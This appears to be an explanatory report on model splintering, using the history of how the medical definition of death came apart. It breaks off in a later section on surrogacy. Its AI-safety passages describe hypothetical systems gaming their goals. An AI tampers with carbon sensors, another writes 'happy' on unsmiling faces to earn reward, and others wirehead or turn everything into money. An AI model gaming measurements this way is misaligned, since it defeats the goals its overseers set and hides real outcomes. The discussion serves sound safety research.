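# Model splintering: why concepts stop working when their correlated features come apart

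## What model splintering means

Model splintering is the breakdown of a concept when the properties people used to identify its members stop occurring together. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named it in 2020, and the usual example is death. According to *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, people before the twentieth century defined death as the stopping of the heart. That worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain occurred together, and the heart was easy to check. As medicine advanced, a patient whose heart had stopped could be out of bed the next day. A police AI that had learned the old definition would count heart transplant patients as dead and arrest their surgeons.

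Doctors now generally judge by the brain instead. Franklin and colleagues expect the definition to change again if anyone learns to rebuild a damaged brain.

### The basic terms

A *feature* is any property that a person or a machine can use to tell cases apart, such as a heartbeat or a colour. Two features *correlate* when knowing one helps to predict the other. If they agree in every case seen so far, the correlation is *complete*, and no one can tell from those cases which of the two matters.

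A *model*, in Armstrong's sense, has three parts: a set of features, the range of situations it covers, and expectations about which features go together. For example, a country doctor in 1850 had a model of dying that covered sickrooms and accidents. Its features were things such as pulse, breath and response to a pinch. The doctor mainly expected that once the pulse stopped, the other features would disappear too and not return. This model worked well for the patients the doctor saw.

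The remaining terms come from machine learning. The *training distribution* is the mix of cases on which a person or system formed a concept, and the *deployment distribution* is the mix that person or system encounters afterwards. Any difference between the two is a *distribution shift*. Franklin and colleagues treat splintering as one of the problems that such shifts cause. They add that shifts are so common that all machine learning models degrade in use, a strong claim for which they give no figures.

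Many shifts don't cause splintering, though. If a hospital starts admitting older patients, its mix of cases changes, but "dead" works as well as before if pulse, breathing and brain activity still stop together. Splintering starts with cases in which features that used to occur together no longer do.

### Bleggs and rubes

Armstrong took his working example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, who made it up in 2008 for the essay *Disguised Queries*. A new factory worker has to sort objects from a conveyor belt. Blue eggs, or "bleggs", go in one bin and red cubes, or "rubes", go in the other. The worker soon notices that the two kinds differ in other ways as well, and in a sequel, *Neural Categories*, Yudkowsky put the whole list in one place:

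| Feature | Typical blegg | Typical rube |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | Blue | Red |
| Shape | Egg | Cube |
| Surface | Furred | Smooth |
| Touch | Flexible | Hard |
| Passage of light | Opaque | Translucent |
| In the dark | Glows | Does not glow |
| Metal inside | Vanadium | Palladium |

Seven features with two values each allow 128 combinations, but nearly every object on the belt has one of just two, so a single word can convey all seven features. A worker who glimpses a patch of blue can say "blegg" and expect fur and vanadium. A worker who sorts by colour and another who sorts by touch will fill the bins in almost exactly the same way, and neither has much reason to find out that they use different features.

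Yudkowsky compared two ways in which a mind might store all this. It could link every feature to every other, which takes 21 links for seven features, or it could link each feature to one central "blegg" unit, which takes seven. The saving grows as the features multiply, and he guessed that brains work more like the version with the central unit. That convenience has a price. Somebody who thinks by way of the category would probably fail to notice if sea-blue objects never glowed, unless a whole batch of them turned up together when the lights went off. (This is armchair psychology on Yudkowsky's part; he reports no experiment.)

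The correlations in his factory were never perfect. About 98% of blue, furred, flexible, opaque eggs contain vanadium, and the other 2% contain palladium. Vanadium is found in 95% of purple bleggs and 92% of hard ones. Susan the Senior Sorter puts a purple egg in the blegg bin without hesitation, because it is like the rest in every other way. "Blegg" is a *cluster concept*, meaning that its members share many correlated features, but no single feature or fixed set of features defines it. Such concepts still work despite a fair number of exceptions.

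A blue furred egg with palladium inside is harder to classify. The factory wants the metal, so the egg should go in the rube bin. But palladium eggs glow in the dark as often as other blue eggs do, so anyone predicting whether this one will glow should treat it as a blegg. People had been using "Is it a blegg?" to ask at least two different questions, and they didn't have to specify which one they meant until they found this egg.

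Armstrong's slides, *“Generalised” models*, add an object between the two kinds: a red, furred egg that contains vanadium and does not glow. It has the shape, surface and metal of a blegg but the colour and darkness of a rube. A worker who sorts by colour and a worker who sorts by touch will now put it in different bins, though both methods have always worked before. Three of its five features are those of a blegg, but nobody at the factory ever agreed that the features should count equally. A buyer who wants vanadium would want it sorted with the bleggs, while a buyer who wants night lights would not.

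How much this matters depends on how often it happens. The factory can handle one such egg in a million by hand. If red eggs and blue cubes start to arrive by the thousand, "blegg" and "rube" will be of little use for prediction, and the workers will need new words.

### Where the idea came from

Armstrong introduced model splintering in an online essay in August 2020. He complained that many proposals for making AI safe look fine in a simplified model of the world but become dangerously vague in a fuller one. Suppose a company's owners tell an AI chief executive to maximise money. As long as the law holds and no individual can gain very much power, the AI will behave roughly like a human chief executive. Without those limits, the same instruction could lead it to feed everything there is into a money-making process that produces nothing of value. Armstrong wanted researchers to study the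 step from one imperfect model to the next, rather than try to approximate a perfect model that nobody has.

In 2021 he restated the idea in terms of features. He wrote that most descriptive labels stand for collections of correlated features, and that splintering happens when those features stop being correlated and the label no longer fits as well. His example was happiness. Smiling, saying in a survey that one is happy and having certain chemicals in the brain usually go together. But people with frozen face muscles can be happy without smiling, and a trivial program can print "I am happy" forever.

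By 2023, Franklin and colleagues had extended the claim from "most" human concepts to every one outside mathematics, writing that each refers to a collection of correlated features. They assert this more than they argue for it, and philosophers and psychologists have disputed such claims for decades. In the death example, splintering doesn't depend on this claim being true. The police AI arrests the wrong people whether death is a bundle of features or a single condition and a stopped heart was only a sign of it.

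Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, his colleague at the company Aligned AI, later separated four ideas that they had been running together:

- *Model splintering*: features or concepts that work in one model of the world break down in another.
- *Value splintering*, or reward splintering: a goal, value or reward stops making sense because the concepts in it have splintered.
- *Concept extrapolation*: the repair, which means extending a concept to the new setting while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.
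- *Value extrapolation*: the same repair when the concept is a value, a goal or a reward.

If engineers build an AI to prevent deaths, heart surgery splinters the concept of "death" and therefore the AI's goal. Somebody (or the AI) has to work out what preventing deaths should now involve.

Values get their own terms because mistakes about them do more harm. In 2021, Armstrong gave the example of a person who cannot form new memories. If an observer who is only describing this person decides that they lack "true happiness", the decision only changes how the term is used. But if an AI whose goal is to increase happiness decides the same thing, it could sacrifice that person's happiness to other ends.

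### What pulls features apart

Sometimes a concept stops working because the world changes. With modern surgery, a patient's heart could stop and the patient could still recover, a combination that earlier doctors had no need to allow for.

A concept can splinter even when the world hasn't changed, because people learn to tell apart two things they used to treat as one. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gave the example of temperature. The old idea behind "it feels hot today" has split into the temperature of physics, which is the rate at which a system's energy changes with its entropy (roughly, its disorder), and the sensation of heat, which belongs to neuroscience. A metal railing and a wooden bench at the same winter temperature feel quite different to the hand, and they did so long before anyone had a thermometer.

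Sometimes an agent's own actions break the correlation. Franklin and colleagues imagine an AI tasked with cutting carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors. If the AI tampers with the sensors, the readings fall but the air stays the same. Armstrong described a smaller example to AXRP. In a set of images, every smiling face came with the word "happy" and every unsmiling face with the word "sad", and an AI earned its reward according to these labels. As long as the expression and the word always matched, there was no need to ask which one the reward was for. Once the AI could change the text on images it produced, it made unsmiling faces with "happy" written on them.

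An agent rewarded through a measurement can have an incentive to cause this last kind of breakdown, because it may get more reward by separating the measurement from the thing measured. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle from monetary economics that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Armstrong counts Goodhart problems as splintering, along with wireheading, in which an AI takes over the channel that delivers its reward.

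These causes overlap. Surgeons changed the world by acting on it, but they were not trying to fool a definition. Armstrong said that the AI with the altered captions could equally well be described as having gained power or knowledge.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

When features separate, the new case may have a right answer that the learner misses, or it may have no answer yet.

This report uses *proxy failure* for cases where a system misses something because it relies on a feature that used to accompany it, even though the concept itself still applies. Franklin and colleagues cite a program that seemed to be good at finding pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in X-rays. On closer inspection, it was detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a program could miss patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, whom doctors most need to find. A radiologist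 who spotted the collapse in one of these patients would have no doubt about what to call it.

In a case of *indeterminacy*, past use of the concept doesn't determine whether it applies, even for the people whose concept it is. Yudkowsky's example in *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* is whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in a forest and nobody hears it. Vibrations in the air and the experience of hearing normally occur together. In the empty forest there are vibrations but no hearing, and people who agree on this still argue about whether there was a sound. Yudkowsky explains the continuing dispute by something like the central unit in his sketch of the mind. After every feature has its value, the unit for "sound" can still be on or off, and from the inside that feels like an undiscovered fact.

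More human labels can correct a proxy failure, for instance labels for X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains. But Armstrong argued in 2020 that asking people is not enough in cases of indeterminacy, because their preferences themselves do not cover the case, and someone has to find a way to resolve it.

The concept of death has had both problems. The police AI's arrests are proxy failures, since everyone else agrees that the patient is alive. But when ventilators kept patients' hearts beating after their brains had failed, doctors themselves had to decide whether to call those patients dead.

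### From a repainted car to a revolution in physics

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Armstrong whether model splintering was only about discoveries of how the world works, or also about going somewhere new where things are slightly different. Armstrong replied that these lie on a continuum. At one end is a car with a new coat of paint, which is obviously still a car. At the other is a change of ontology, the basic kinds of thing a theory takes to exist, after which it may be quite unclear what to do with the old concepts.

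How much our picture of the world changes is a poor guide to how hard its concepts will be to repair. By Armstrong's account, relativity overturned the Newtonian picture, yet energy and inertial mass could each be extended in essentially one way, while the everyday concept "hot" ended up with two successors. He warned that physics may mislead here, because its extensions look clear and unique but physicists might have discarded rival versions along the way. He most wants an AI to extend concepts like a flourishing world, which he said nobody has defined rigorously across the futures an AI might bring about.

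## How the medical definition of death came apart

In 1850, a dying person lost heartbeat, breathing, consciousness and brain function within minutes, and the body decayed over the following days. These changes happened together because the heart, lungs and brain depend on one another.

The heart has its own pacemaker and can beat without signals from the brain, but it needs oxygen. The lungs take in oxygen only while the brainstem, the stalk between the brain and the spinal cord, keeps the diaphragm moving. The brainstem needs blood from the heart. A failure anywhere in this loop spreads to the rest. If the heart stops, the person passes out in ten to fifteen seconds, the brain's electrical activity goes flat within about half a minute, and breathing is reduced to a few gasps. If breathing stops first, as in drowning, the heart can keep beating for several minutes before it runs out of oxygen.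 If an injury destroys the brainstem, breathing stops, and then the heart stops for lack of oxygen. The French anatomist Xavier Bichat had worked out much of this by 1800, when he sorted deaths by whether they began in the heart, the lungs or the brain.

Decay was the one sign of death that nobody doubted, but it was always slower to appear. Muscles stiffen after a few hours, and visible rot usually takes a day or more, so decay was useless to a doctor who had to decide quickly.

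### How clear the old definition was

Many people before 1900 would have disagreed with Franklin and colleagues, who write that a stopped heart could serve as the definition of death partly because it was "clear and easy to measure". In 1740 the Paris anatomist Jacques-Bénigne Winslow argued that putrefaction was the only certain sign of death. The physician Jean-Jacques Bruhier translated Winslow's Latin thesis into French and added dozens of stories about people who woke in their coffins. From the 1790s, German towns built waiting mortuaries, where attendants watched over corpses until they began to rot, sometimes with strings running from the fingers to a bell. In 1896 the English campaigner William Tebb helped found an association for the prevention of premature burial.

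Most of the stories were hearsay, and there is little good evidence that anyone ever revived in a waiting mortuary. But the worry was reasonable, because a doctor feeling the wrist can miss a faint pulse, especially in somebody who is very cold or has taken opium. The stethoscope, which René Laennec invented in 1816, made the absence of a heartbeat a much more reliable sign of death. In the 1840s another French doctor, Eugène Bouchut, won a prize from the Academy of Sciences for proposing that doctors diagnose death when they could hear no heartbeat through a stethoscope for several minutes.

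So the primer is wrong about "easy to measure", at least before the stethoscope. But the fear of premature burial does little to weaken its main point. Everyone in the dispute agreed that a woman with a faint heartbeat was alive and that burying her would be a terrible mistake. They were arguing about proxy failure. A missing pulse at the wrist did not always mean a stopped heart, and better instruments could fix that problem.

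People used to define death by more than the heart alone. In the 1960s, *Black's Law Dictionary*, the standard American reference, still defined death as a "total stoppage of the circulation of the blood" together with the resulting loss of breathing and other vital functions. The editors could list several features because they had never had to decide which one mattered most.

### Machines that broke the loop

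Breathing was the first sign of life to separate from the others. During the 1952 polio epidemic in Copenhagen, the anaesthetist Bjørn Ibsen had doctors cut openings in the windpipes of paralysed patients so that medical students could squeeze air into their lungs by hand. The students worked in shifts for weeks. Many of these patients were awake, and no one considered them dead even though they could not breathe unaided.

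Mechanical ventilators soon replaced the students, and hospitals began to use the machines on people with severe brain injuries. In 1959 *Le coma dépassé* (roughly, "a state beyond coma"), by the Paris doctors Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon, described 23 patients who had no consciousness, no reflexes, no breathing of their own and no electrical activity in the brain. These patients could not maintain their body temperature, and they needed drugs to maintain their blood pressure. Their hearts were beating because the ventilator supplied oxygen. Without a ventilator their hearts would have stopped within minutes, so no doctor before the 1950s could have met such a patient.

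Mollaret and Goulon did not say that these patients were dead. Two years earlier, a group of anaesthetists had asked Pope Pius XII a similar question. He replied that doctors need not keep ventilating a hopeless case, and that medicine, not the Church, should determine the moment of death. This was a case of indeterminacy, because the doctors knew the state of every organ they could examine and still could not say whether the word "dead" applied.

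Heart surgery separated the features in the opposite way. In 1953 the American surgeon John Gibbon closed a hole in a young woman's heart while a heart-lung machine did the work of her heart and lungs, and she recovered. Surgeons repairing the aorta sometimes cool the patient to around 18°C and switch the pump off, then warm the patient up again. For half an hour or so there is no heartbeat, circulation, breathing or detectable brain activity. The patient is still alive, despite lacking nearly every item on the old list, because the functions can come back.

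In December 1967 Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant, in Cape Town. The recipient, Louis Washkansky, lived for 18 days after surgeons removed his own heart. Transplantation gave surgeons a practical reason to care about the patients whom Mollaret and Goulon had described. A heart deteriorates quickly once it stops, so the best donor is somebody whose heart is still beating. But surgeons must not take a heart from anybody who is alive, a principle ethicists now call the dead donor rule.

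### The Harvard committee and the two-part law

Eight months after Barnard's operation a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed counting irreversible coma as death. Its chairman was Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist well known for exposing unethical experiments on patients. The report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), set out what doctors should look for:

- no response to anything, including intense pain
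- no movement during an hour of observation, and no attempt to breathe in three minutes off the ventilator
- no reflexes, with pupils fixed and wide
- a flat electroencephalogram (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), which the committee considered valuable confirmation

Doctors were to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later and to rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs, because both can mimic the condition.

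Beecher's committee gave two reasons for the change. Patients who would never wake were a burden on their families, on hospitals and on others who needed the beds, and outdated criteria were causing controversy over organs for transplant. As critics have said ever since, these are reasons to want an answer but don't show that the patients were dead.

Courts also had to decide when a person was dead. In a 1974 California murder case, surgeons had removed the shooting victim's beating heart for transplant, and the defence argued that they, not the defendant, had killed him. The judge told the jury that the victim was dead once his brain was dead. Other courts and states dealt with the problem in different ways until 1981, when a presidential commission on medical ethics recommended a single text, the Uniform Determination of Death Act. The Uniform Law Commission, whose lawyers draft model statutes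 for the states, had written it with the country's main medical and legal associations.

Under the act, a person is dead after either "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Doctors must determine death by "accepted medical standards". Most states have adopted the act or a similar law.

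The lawyers kept the heart standard for death and added the brain standard as an alternative. This history is often described, inaccurately, as a move from the heart to the brain, and the primer comes close to describing it that way. Doctors still declare the great majority of deaths by the heart standard. A heart surgery patient counts as alive under the act because it requires the loss of function to be "irreversible". The police AI in the primer would not have arrested surgeons if its makers had included that word.

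In *On the Definition and Criterion of Death* (1981), the neurologist James Bernat and the philosophers Charles Culver and Bernard Gert addressed why two such different conditions should both count as death. They argued that people had been confusing three separate tasks. The *definition* states what "death" means, which for them was the permanent loss of "functioning of the organism as a whole". The *criterion* is a bodily condition that holds exactly when the definition does, and they chose permanent loss of function in the entire brain. The *tests* are how a doctor checks at the bedside whether the criterion holds.

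They used "organism as a whole" to mean the coordination that makes a body more than a set of living parts. Skin cells can survive for a day after burial, so death cannot require every cell to die. They thought the brain did the coordinating, by regulating breathing, temperature, blood pressure and hormones. On this view a stopped heart is only a test for death, which works because a brain without blood soon loses all its functions. The act's two criteria then identify the same event, so death again appears to be a single concept.

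The repair depends on two factual claims: that a body without a working brain stops functioning as a whole, and that the bedside tests detect the loss of all brain function. Evidence has since accumulated against both.

### When the brain criterion divided

In the 1970s and 1980s, doctors commonly said that a brain-dead patient's heart would stop within days regardless of treatment. Alan Shewmon, a paediatric neurologist who had once defended brain death as a definition of death, tested this claim in *Chronic "Brain Death"* (1998). He found about 175 reported cases in which the body had survived for at least a week, and 56 had enough detail to analyse. Seven of those survived for at least six months, and one had by then survived for more than 14 years. Younger patients survived longer. Many bodies were unstable at first and then settled, and some patients went home on ventilators.

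The longest survivor, known as T.K., caught meningitis at age four. His body grew, healed wounds and fought off infections for about twenty years, and the autopsy found that his brain had become a calcified shell with no recognisable nerve cells. Brain-dead women have also carried pregnancies. Majid Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues reviewed the published cases in 2010 and counted 30 such women and 12 babies who survived the newborn period.

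We can't tell from these numbers how long a typical brain-dead body could last. Doctors nearly always turn off the ventilator or remove organs within a few days, so long survivors come from unusual families and hospitals, and some of the older reports do not record a full examination. But one clear counterexample is enough to refute Bernat's definition, and T.K. is hard to explain away because a body that grows for years is doing a good deal of coordinated work. In 2008 a majority of the US President's Council on Bioethics accepted that the old argument had failed, but they kept brain death on new grounds. They argued that a living organism has to act on its surroundings to get what it needs, as an animal does by breathing, and that a body with neither consciousness nor any drive to breathe no longer does so.

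The bedside tests for brain death can miss activity in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. It makes vasopressin, a hormone that causes the kidneys to retain water. If the hypothalamus fails completely, the patient should produce litres of dilute urine every day. Many patients who meet all the bedside criteria for brain death do not, which means that part of the brain is still regulating the body's water. Reviews put the share of such patients at around half, though estimates vary widely between studies. In *Brain Death* (1993), Amir Halevy, an American physician, and Baruch Brody, a philosopher, pointed out that these patients have not lost "all functions of the entire brain", as the act requires, but hospitals routinely declare them dead.

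Bernat answered that "functions" should cover only those critical to the organism as a whole. His critics find the choice of critical functions odd, because regulating the body's salt and water is exactly the kind of coordination he had in mind, while the narrowing of the pupil in bright light, which doctors do test, contributes very little to that coordination.

In 2015 the Nevada Supreme Court considered this mismatch in the case of Aden Hailu, a student who had not woken after surgery. The judges sent the case back for evidence on whether the neurologists' usual guidelines tested for the loss of all brain functions, as the statute required. Nevada's legislature responded in 2017 by writing the guidelines into the law.

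Jahi McMath was legally dead in California but legally alive in New Jersey. She was 13 when she bled heavily and went into cardiac arrest after throat surgery in Oakland in December 2013. Doctors declared her brain dead on December 12, an outside expert appointed by the court agreed, and the county issued a death certificate. Her mother then moved her to New Jersey, where doctors may not declare death based on brain function if doing so would violate the patient's religious beliefs. She went through puberty there and legally died a second time on June 22, 2018, after internal bleeding and liver failure.

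Shewmon examined McMath and studied videos from her family, and concluded that she had sometimes moved on command. A brain scan nine months after the injury showed severe damage but also large areas that had kept their structure. Other neurologists were unconvinced, because the family had chosen which videos to share and no independent team repeated the full tests. If Shewmon was right, McMath's case was a proxy failure, in which the tests failed to detect a living brain. T.K. had no brain left, so his case instead raises the question of whether a body like his should count as dead.

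The medical definition of death also requires the loss of function to be "irreversible". *Restoration of Brain Circulation and Cellular Functions Hours Post-Mortem* (2019) describes an experiment in which Zvonimir Vrselja, Stefano Daniele and colleagues at Yale took pigs' heads from a slaughterhouse and, four hours after death, began pumping an oxygen-carrying fluid through the brains for six hours. Cells used sugar and oxygen again, blood vessels responded to drugs, and neurons in slices of the tissue fired. The team saw no coordinated activity across the brain of the kind associated with consciousness, but the fluid contained a drug that damps nerve activity, so the experiment doesn't show whether such activity would have returned without it.

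No hospital can do anything comparable for a patient, but the result shows how much an "irreversible" loss depends on the equipment available. If irreversible means that nobody could ever undo the loss, doctors can hardly be sure of it before decay sets in, which was roughly Winslow's position in 1740. Many specialists therefore prefer *permanent*, meaning that the function will not return by itself and nobody will restore it. A heart that stopped five minutes ago in a patient who has refused resuscitation has stopped permanently, although a team with a defibrillator might well have restarted it.

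### Where to draw the line

Four positions now compete, and each one takes a different part of the old cluster as the part that matters.

Defenders of the *whole-brain* position, which US law adopted as its second criterion for death, have a strong argument from decapitation. If a machine kept blood moving through a headless body, few people would say that the person had survived. A patient whose whole brain has permanently stopped working is in much the same condition, even though the head is still attached. The position is also cautious, because it requires the loss of consciousness, breathing and bodily coordination together. Its weaknesses are that the hypothalamus still works in some patients diagnosed as brain-dead, and that Shewmon found bodies that kept coordinating their functions long after the diagnosis.

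British doctors have tested only the brainstem since 1976. The neurologist Christopher Pallis gave the best-known defence of this practice. He argued that death is the irreversible loss of both the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe, which depend on the brainstem. This definition has the advantage of matching what doctors can examine at the bedside, and it makes vasopressin irrelevant. But a stroke can destroy the brainstem and leave the upper brain with blood flow and electrical activity. A patient declared dead in London after such a stroke could, on a strict reading of the act, still be alive in New York. Pallis would reply that the patient can never wake up, whatever the instruments record.

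On the *higher-brain* view, which the ethicist Robert Veatch defended from the 1970s, a person dies when they permanently lose the capacity for consciousness. Most people would probably see no benefit to themselves in ten more years of permanent unconsciousness, and this is the only one of the four positions based mainly on that judgement. It also has the most awkward consequence, because it counts patients in a permanent vegetative state as dead, although they have sleep cycles and breathe without help, and nobody is willing to bury a breathing body. Testing for consciousness is also difficult. Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported in 2024 that 60 of 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands had brain activity indicating that they were following the commands.

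Shewmon now defends the *circulatory* position, under which a body with lasting circulation is a living organism, however badly disabled. This fits how biologists treat other organisms, many of which have no brain, and it easily explains T.K.'s case. Soon after the Harvard report, the philosopher Hans Jonas had argued on similar grounds that doctors should not cut into anyone near the border between life and death, because nobody knows exactly where it lies. Decapitation is a problem for the circulatory position, because the headless body on the pump would count as alive. Adopting the position would also end most transplants from donors with beating hearts, or require an open exception to the dead donor rule.

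The neurologist and philosopher Winston Chiong thinks that all four camps share a mistake. In *Brain Death without Definitions* (2005), he argued that nobody has found a strict definition of death because there isn't one. Living things typically share features such as consciousness, unaided breathing and resistance to decay, but no single feature or fixed set is both necessary and sufficient. A healthy adult has all of these features and a buried corpse has none, but a brain-dead patient on a ventilator falls in between, and the meaning of "dead" doesn't settle that case. Chiong still supports the brain criterion as a reasonable way to make a vague word more precise for medicine and law, though he doesn't claim that it is what "dead" always meant.

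The view that death is a cluster concept fits the record of failed definitions better than any rival, and it explains why well-informed doctors can agree about the state of every organ and still disagree about whether a patient is dead. But Shewmon can answer that death has a good definition, which the transplant profession has misapplied since 1968, and the history alone isn't enough to show which view is right. Whether concepts in general are clusters is a wider dispute with its own evidence.

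If Chiong is right, it is less obvious that one line between life and death has to serve every purpose. Halevy and Brody had already drawn that conclusion in 1993 and suggested a separate line for each decision. Roughly, doctors could stop treatment when the capacity for consciousness was permanently lost, surgeons could take organs when the patient met the usual tests for brain death, and undertakers could bury the body when the heart had stopped. This is like sorting an odd egg by its metal for one buyer and by its glow for another. But much of the law, from inheritance to homicide to the dead donor rule, assumes that a person is either dead or not.

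### Attempts to rewrite the law

In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission appointed a committee to update its act. Drafts from 2023 would have replaced "irreversible" with "permanent", and "all functions of the entire brain" with a shorter list of coma, no spontaneous breathing and no brainstem reflexes. This would have made the law match what doctors test. Some participants objected that the changes lowered the standard for death to suit the tests, and others wanted the law to let patients and families refuse a declaration of death based on brain function. In September 2023 the commission paused the work because it saw no prospect of agreement, and the 1981 wording still stands.

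In October 2023, with the law unchanged, David Greer and colleagues published a single consensus guideline for adults and children on behalf of four US medical societies. They defined brain death in terms of permanent loss of function, and said doctors may declare a patient dead even if the hypothalamus is still producing hormones. American doctors therefore follow a professional standard that explicitly allows a brain function to continue, under statutes that require the loss of all brain functions. The usual way to reconcile the two relies heavily on three words in the act, "accepted medical standards".

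The same guideline does not require doctors to get a family's consent before testing, unless state law or hospital policy does. Families are now contesting that too. Ma (2026), in *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny…*, reported that the parents of a two-year-old girl sued Texas Children's Hospital in June to stop it from testing whether she was brain dead. Most such lawsuits begin after the diagnosis. These parents sued earlier because Texas law allows a hospital to withdraw life support once it has declared a patient brain dead, and it cannot make that declaration without the tests. A state legislator who backed them said, "This is not settled science". That is only partly right. Further research could show how often the tests miss a living brain, but not whether a body like T.K.'s is a living child.

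### Restarting the circulation

The newest separation concerns the older half of the act. In *donation after circulatory death*, a patient has usually suffered a severe brain injury but is not brain dead, and the patient or family decides to stop life support. Doctors withdraw the ventilator, wait a few minutes after the heart stops, and declare death. Surgeons then remove the organs. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN, 2026), which runs the US transplant system, counted 943 such donors in 2010 (12% of all deceased donors) and 7,283 in 2024 (43%).

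In August 2026 its board approved new rules for these cases. Surgeons must now wait for "no less than 5 minutes" after circulation stops, whereas the previous text left the length of the wait to local protocols. The wait is meant to rule out autoresuscitation, in which a heart restarts by itself. OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in DCD Protocols* (2025), a notice to hospitals, confirmed reports of heartbeat or breathing returning after doctors had declared death, and called such events extremely rare. Under the new rules, organ teams must report within 24 hours any case that occurs after the waiting period. The person who declares death may not take part in removing or transplanting the organs. Anyone involved, including the family, can call a halt if there is an unresolved disagreement over whether to take the patient off life support.

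The same rules cover donors whom doctors have declared brain dead but whose families want surgeons to follow the circulatory procedure. One person can therefore meet both of the 1981 act's criteria for death.

The rules describe these donors as dead by "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions", a phrase from the act. The American Society of Transplantation's *AST Key Position Statement on Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2022) uses "permanent" instead. "Permanent" is more accurate, because a doctor could still restart many of these hearts after five minutes, and surgeons do restart some of them in the recipients. The donor's circulation is permanently stopped only because everyone has agreed not to restart it.

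*Normothermic regional perfusion* breaks that agreement. Minutes after doctors declare the donor dead, surgeons connect the body to a pump that sends warm, oxygenated blood through the organs again, and they block the vessels that lead to the brain. The organs last better, and more than 109,000 Americans are waiting for a transplant, according to NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026). But doctors declared the donor dead because circulation had stopped and nobody would restart it. Lainie Friedman Ross, a bioethicist at the University of Rochester, told NPR that surgeons who use the procedure are taking organs from "people who are no longer dead".

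Supporters' best reply is that circulation only ever mattered because it supplied the brain. If no blood reaches the brain, the brain is dead or soon will be, and pumping blood through the liver doesn't change that. This is Bernat, Culver and Gert's view that a stopped heart is only a test for death. The position is coherent, but it isn't what the act provides, since the first route to death in the 1981 text doesn't mention the brain. Supporters who rely on the brain should arguably have to show that the brain criterion has been met, and nobody does that five minutes after the heart stops.

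Whether the procedure is ethical therefore depends entirely on blocking the vessels, and the block can fail. According to OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025), a second notice to hospitals, blood has reached the brain in a few verified cases. The network listed slipped clamps, unusual anatomy and small side vessels as possible causes. Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon who was the first to report such cases to the federal government, told NPR that staff had seen "signs of life".

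The August rules address the procedure mainly by specifying what families must be told beforehand. If a team expects to use it, OPTN requires that families be told why, that some organ function will probably return, and how surgeons will keep blood from reaching the brain. Members of the public had asked how death stays permanent once the pump is turned on. OPTN replied that this was outside the scope of the proposal and would belong in a separate policy.

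The board approved the first part of that policy on November 6, 2026, and it takes effect on December 6. NPR reports that surgeons are to cut open the blocked vessels as well as clamp them, so that any blood getting past the clamp drains away before it reaches the brain. The policy also recommends against drugs that would paralyse the donor and hide any movement. Critics replied that most surgeons already clamp and cut, and that the policy does not settle whether the donor is dead.

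While drafting the policy, OPTN wrote in its *Response to Questions from the Community* that if a donor shows signs of life, the procedure is to stop and the original care team is to resume "patient care". Doctors would then be treating somebody they had already declared dead. That is surely the right thing to do, and it means the declaration is in practice provisional for as long as blood might reach the brain.

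The table shows which of the old features are present in each case. Decay has no column because none of these bodies has begun to rot.

| Case | Heartbeat | Blood flow | Unaided breathing | Consciousness | Brain function | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart surgery on a heart-lung machine | Stopped | By pump | No | Suspended | Reduced by anaesthetic | Alive |
| Surgery under deep cooling | Stopped | None | No | Suspended | None detectable, but returns | Alive |
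| Permanent vegetative state | Yes | Yes | Yes | None apparent | Brainstem works | Alive |
| Brainstem destroyed, upper brain partly working | Yes | Yes | No | No | Some, in the upper brain | Dead in the UK; alive on a strict reading of US law |
| Brain death on a ventilator | Yes | Yes, except in the brain | No | No | None on bedside tests; hormones in perhaps half | Dead in most US states |
| T.K., over about 20 years | Yes | Yes | No | No | None found at autopsy | Met the brain criterion; Shewmon counts him as alive |
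| Jahi McMath, 2014 to 2018 | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | Disputed | Dead in California, alive in New Jersey |
| Pig brain in the Yale experiment | No heart | By pump | No | No sign | Cells active, no coordinated activity | Dead |
| Donor five minutes after the heart stops | Stopped | None | No | No | None detectable; loss perhaps still reversible | Dead in US practice |
| Donor during regional perfusion | Often restarted | By pump, with the brain blocked off | No | No, if the block holds | None, if the block holds | Dead in US practice; critics disagree |

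## Motherhood, mass, honour and other concepts that divided

Death is one of several concepts that new machines or discoveries have divided. Philosophers of technology call such cases *conceptual disruption*. In *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (2023), Jeroen Hopster and colleagues define this as a challenge to a concept's meaning that may lead people to revise it. They describe three types. In a *gap*, people have no concept for the new thing. In an *overlap*, more than one concept seems to fit and people are unsure which to use. In a *misalignment*, an existing concept applies easily, but applying it conflicts with its users' values.

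The types are hard to tell apart in practice. Hopster once treated brain-dead patients on ventilators as an overlap between life and death, while his co-author Guido Löhr treated them as a gap, which the new term "brain death" filled. What people did next is easier to establish, and it varied a great deal.

### Two women with a claim to be the mother

Until the 1980s, any woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother, and she usually meant to raise it. Adoption could separate birth from upbringing, but the law had long recognised adoptive mothers alongside natural ones. Then in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, allowed one woman to carry an embryo made from another woman's egg.

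Crispina Calvert had no womb after a hysterectomy, but she still produced eggs. In January 1990 she and her husband Mark signed a contract with Anna Johnson, who agreed to carry their embryo and give up all parental rights for $10,000, payable in instalments. The couple and Johnson fell out during the pregnancy. Johnson demanded the rest of the money and said she would otherwise keep the baby, and both sides went to court.

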